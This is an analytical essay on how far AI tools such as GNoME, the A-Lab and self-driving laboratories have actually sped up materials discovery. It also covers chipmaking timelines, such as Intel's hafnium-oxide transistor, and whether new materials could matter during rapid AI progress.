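Many of the stable crystals predicted by DeepMind's GNoME may not be new or useful. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, picked ten of them at random and found a close relative of each in a database of known crystals. About 11 percent of GNoME's entries contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which makes most of those entries useless for ordinary products. Cheetham and Seshadri found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, realistic and useful. DeepMind said it stood by "all claims" in its paper, according to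 Silicon Republic.

A common problem is *disorder*. The calculations give each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in a furnace similar atoms often swap places at random. GNoME's list includes a crystal in which terbium and samarium sit in separate positions, although their ions have the same charge and almost the same size. In practice the two elements would almost certainly mix, and the result would look like a variant of a familiar compound.

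Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton found the same problem in the A-Lab's results. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), they and their co-authors concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. About two thirds of its reported successes were probably known disordered compounds. The software had also misread many of the X-ray patterns, some of which fitted a mixture of known substances better than the supposed new material.

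Ceder replied in December 2023 with more data, which he said confirmed that the A-Lab had made the compounds. Chemistry World (2024) reports that he accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better, but said his team had wanted to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

*Nature* later published a correction, which *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) dates to 2026. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say they meant that the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because their software had seen it during training, and reclassified four others as inconclusive. That left 36 successes out of 57. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

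The correction leaves part of the dispute open, because Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of a target material as a success. But even on their own account, they can no longer claim to have discovered dozens of materials. The A-Lab is better evidence that robots can quickly do the routine work of making powders than that they can discover new materials.

The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reports that only 30 percent of the A-Lab's 353 recipes produced their targets. In 11 of the 17 clear failures, the reaction was too slow. The A-Lab normally heated its samples for only four hours and could not regrind and reheat them. When people reground samples by hand and reheated them at higher temperatures, they obtained two more of the targets. Better reasoning would have helped little with those two unless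 the robots could also have done the extra steps.

### How many predicted compounds chemists can make

Other chemists have since tested such predictions by a stricter standard. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly stable. Eight formed an ordered crystal, though not always the one with the lowest predicted energy. Chemists had already made three of those eight, and only three were completely new.

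Di Gianluca and colleagues then looked for what the eight successes had in common. Of the 34 candidates, 11 had a low predicted chance of disorder, a low enough calculated energy and a structure that would stay stable as its atoms vibrated. All eight successes were among these 11, so selecting candidates by the three criteria would have raised the success rate from 24 to 73 percent. This is encouraging, because the checks take little time or money. But the researchers identified the criteria after seeing the results, so the success rate could be lower for other compounds.

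Results from other groups vary widely. One group made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a well-understood chemical family. Another tried to make 15 predicted sulphides and selenides and made none. Microsoft's MatterGen, an AI system that generates crystal structures, proposed an oxide of tantalum and chromium. Juelsholt (2025) notes in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* that chemists could make it only in a disordered form. Others had already made that form in 1971, according to Di Gianluca and colleagues.

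AI might learn to predict disorder as well as it now predicts energies, but it needs suitable data. Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that AI must be combined with chemical knowledge because data are scarce and synthesis is complicated.

### How much faster self-driving laboratories are

Newer laboratories mostly improve materials that people have already chosen, which suits automation better than searching for new ones. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) describes PoLARIS, a system at North Carolina State University that ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free nanocrystals brighter. Another group took two hours to test 30 catalysts for turning carbon dioxide into other chemicals, according to *The convergent laboratory* (2026). pv magazine's *Fabricating perovskite solar cells with robotic boxes* (2026) reports that a robotic platform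 has made and tested over 50,000 solar cells based on perovskites, a family of crystals, with efficiencies of up to 27 percent.

These figures show how fast the machines work, but not how much time they save compared with people. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies that compared ways of choosing experiments. In the typical case, a self-driving laboratory needed a sixth as many experiments to reach a given result as the method it was compared with. In most of the studies, that method was choosing experiments at random, and a good chemist does better than that. Many of the studies also reused old data instead of running new experiments.

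Robots can also shorten each experiment, though often by less. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) cites a robotic system that made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, which is 1.7 times as fast. Another laboratory heated samples in ten minutes instead of two to six hours. The paper also cites a forecast that self-driving laboratories could eventually speed up discovery by 10 to 100 times, but nobody has measured a gain of that size from first idea to finished product.

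If a laboratory needed a sixth as many experiments and did each one 1.7 times as fast, its work would go ten times as fast. That might still do little to shorten the whole process of developing a material. A 2011 White House paper launching the Materials Genome Initiative, an earlier attempt to speed up the field, estimated that a new class of material typically takes 10 to 20 years to get from initial research to first use. If laboratory work accounts for 3 years out of 15, doing it ten times as fast saves 2.7 years, and the whole process still takes more than 12.

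### Companies and government programmes

Both 2023 projects have led to companies that plan to produce their own experimental data. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who helped lead GNoME, co-founded Periodic Labs in 2025. Ceder became chief science officer of Radical AI, which says it can make and test more than 25 alloys a day (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab*). Radical AI raised $55 million in July 2025, and a competitor, Lila Sciences, has raised hundreds of millions. Investors evidently expect experimental data to be valuable, but the figure of 25 alloys a day is the company's own and doesn't show whether any of the alloys are useful.

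Governments are paying for similar work. In November 2025 President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order. The order directed the US Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models with robotic laboratories, and to demonstrate a first version of the combined system within 270 days. The department aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Even a doubling would be far smaller than the roughly tenfold acceleration Amodei forecasts for biology.

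The department's Argonne National Laboratory has developed AI agents that run complicated simulations from start to finish, according to its *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026). The agents let more scientists run a difficult kind of simulation, but they speed up prediction, which was already the fastest step. Argonne also has a self-driving laboratory, Polybot. According to the University of Chicago, it produced a polymer that conducts ions and electrons 2.5 times as well as earlier versions, with people and AI sharing the decisions.

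Canada's main programme is the Acceleration Consortium, which has 50 self-driving laboratories at the University of Toronto. Its *Impact Report* (2026) says a company that grew out of the consortium finds new cooling fluids for data centres about 100 times as fast as usual. The report does not count the time needed to get a new fluid into data centres.

There seems to be no well-documented case yet of industry using an AI-discovered material on a large scale. This is weak evidence about how useful AI will be, because GNoME is only three years old and new materials usually take at least ten years to get there.

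### Why a known material took years to reach a chip

The later steps can be slow even for a known material. A transistor has a thin insulating layer between its gate and its channel. For decades chipmakers used silicon dioxide for this layer, but by the early 2000s they had thinned it to about 1.2 nanometres, or roughly five atoms, and current was leaking through. Hafnium oxide, which chemists had known for decades, could do the same job in a thicker layer that would leak much less.

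With the new insulator and the usual silicon gate, transistors needed too much voltage to switch on, and electrons moved through them too slowly. Intel's engineers had to replace the silicon gate with metal, find a different metal for each of the two types of transistor, and learn to deposit the insulator one atomic layer at a time. Intel announced a working combination in November 2003 and began selling processors made this way in November 2007.

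Most of those four years went into scaling up the process and making it reliable. Each of the new chips contained about 410 million transistors. If one transistor in a million had been faulty, every chip would have had about 400 bad ones. For nine chips in ten to have none, the failure rate had to be below about one in four billion. Chipmakers can include spare circuits to make up for some faults, but a process that works in a laboratory must still become far more reliable before it works in a factory.

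AI could probably have saved some of this time. A silicon wafer takes about three months to pass through a factory, so four years allows about 16 rounds of changing something and waiting for finished chips. If better planning had cut that to six rounds, engineers would have needed 18 months. They already shorten some rounds by testing partly finished wafers, and AI could help them get more from each test.

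A 2023 experiment at the equipment maker Lam Research supports a modest version of this idea. Keren Kanarik and colleagues asked engineers and algorithms to find settings for a simulated step in chipmaking. The engineers were better than the algorithms at the start but worse at the final adjustments. Having an engineer begin and an algorithm finish cost half as much as relying on the best engineer alone.

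AI can also shorten tests of how long a product lasts. In 2019 Kristen Severson and colleagues used data from the first 100 charging cycles of lithium-ion batteries to predict their total lifetimes, with an error of about 9 percent. The batteries lasted between 150 and 2,300 cycles, but all had the same chemistry. If a new material fails in a different way, engineers have to run some batteries until they fail before they can trust such a prediction. They also have to wait for new machines and factories, unless the material works in existing equipment.

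### Whether better materials would arrive in time

If an intelligence explosion could run for a year or two on software alone, undiscovered materials would almost certainly arrive too late to affect that period. Intel's last four years of work would still have taken 16 months if AI had made it three times as fast, and Intel already had a working transistor when those years began. Someone starting from a predicted crystal would first have to make it, measure it and build a transistor from it.

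By Forethought's figures, existing designs also leave chipmakers room for more than a year of improvements, even if AI makes chip research ten times as fast. AI could use that time to prepare the next material. A more capable system might also choose materials that existing factories can handle instead of waiting for the best ones. This could work, but only if factories learned from each round of production much faster than they do now.

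The materials most likely to help the hardware loop soon are ones that laboratories have already made, such as molybdenum for wiring or films a few atoms thick for transistors. The remaining work is mostly repeatedly adjusting how they are made, which self-driving laboratories do well. Cooling fluids could arrive even sooner because data centres can use them without changing how chips are made, but they would add much less computing power than better chips.

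Materials discovery would matter more if AI progress depended on hardware for a decade or longer. New devices could then reach factories while AI progress was still accelerating, and slow materials research could stop the acceleration. In the faster scenarios, new materials would mainly affect what happened afterwards, including how cheaply people could store electricity and build things. Some of these benefits could appear within a few years, because a battery company can start selling to a small market while it improves its factory, but replacing most of the world's cars and power stations would take much longer.
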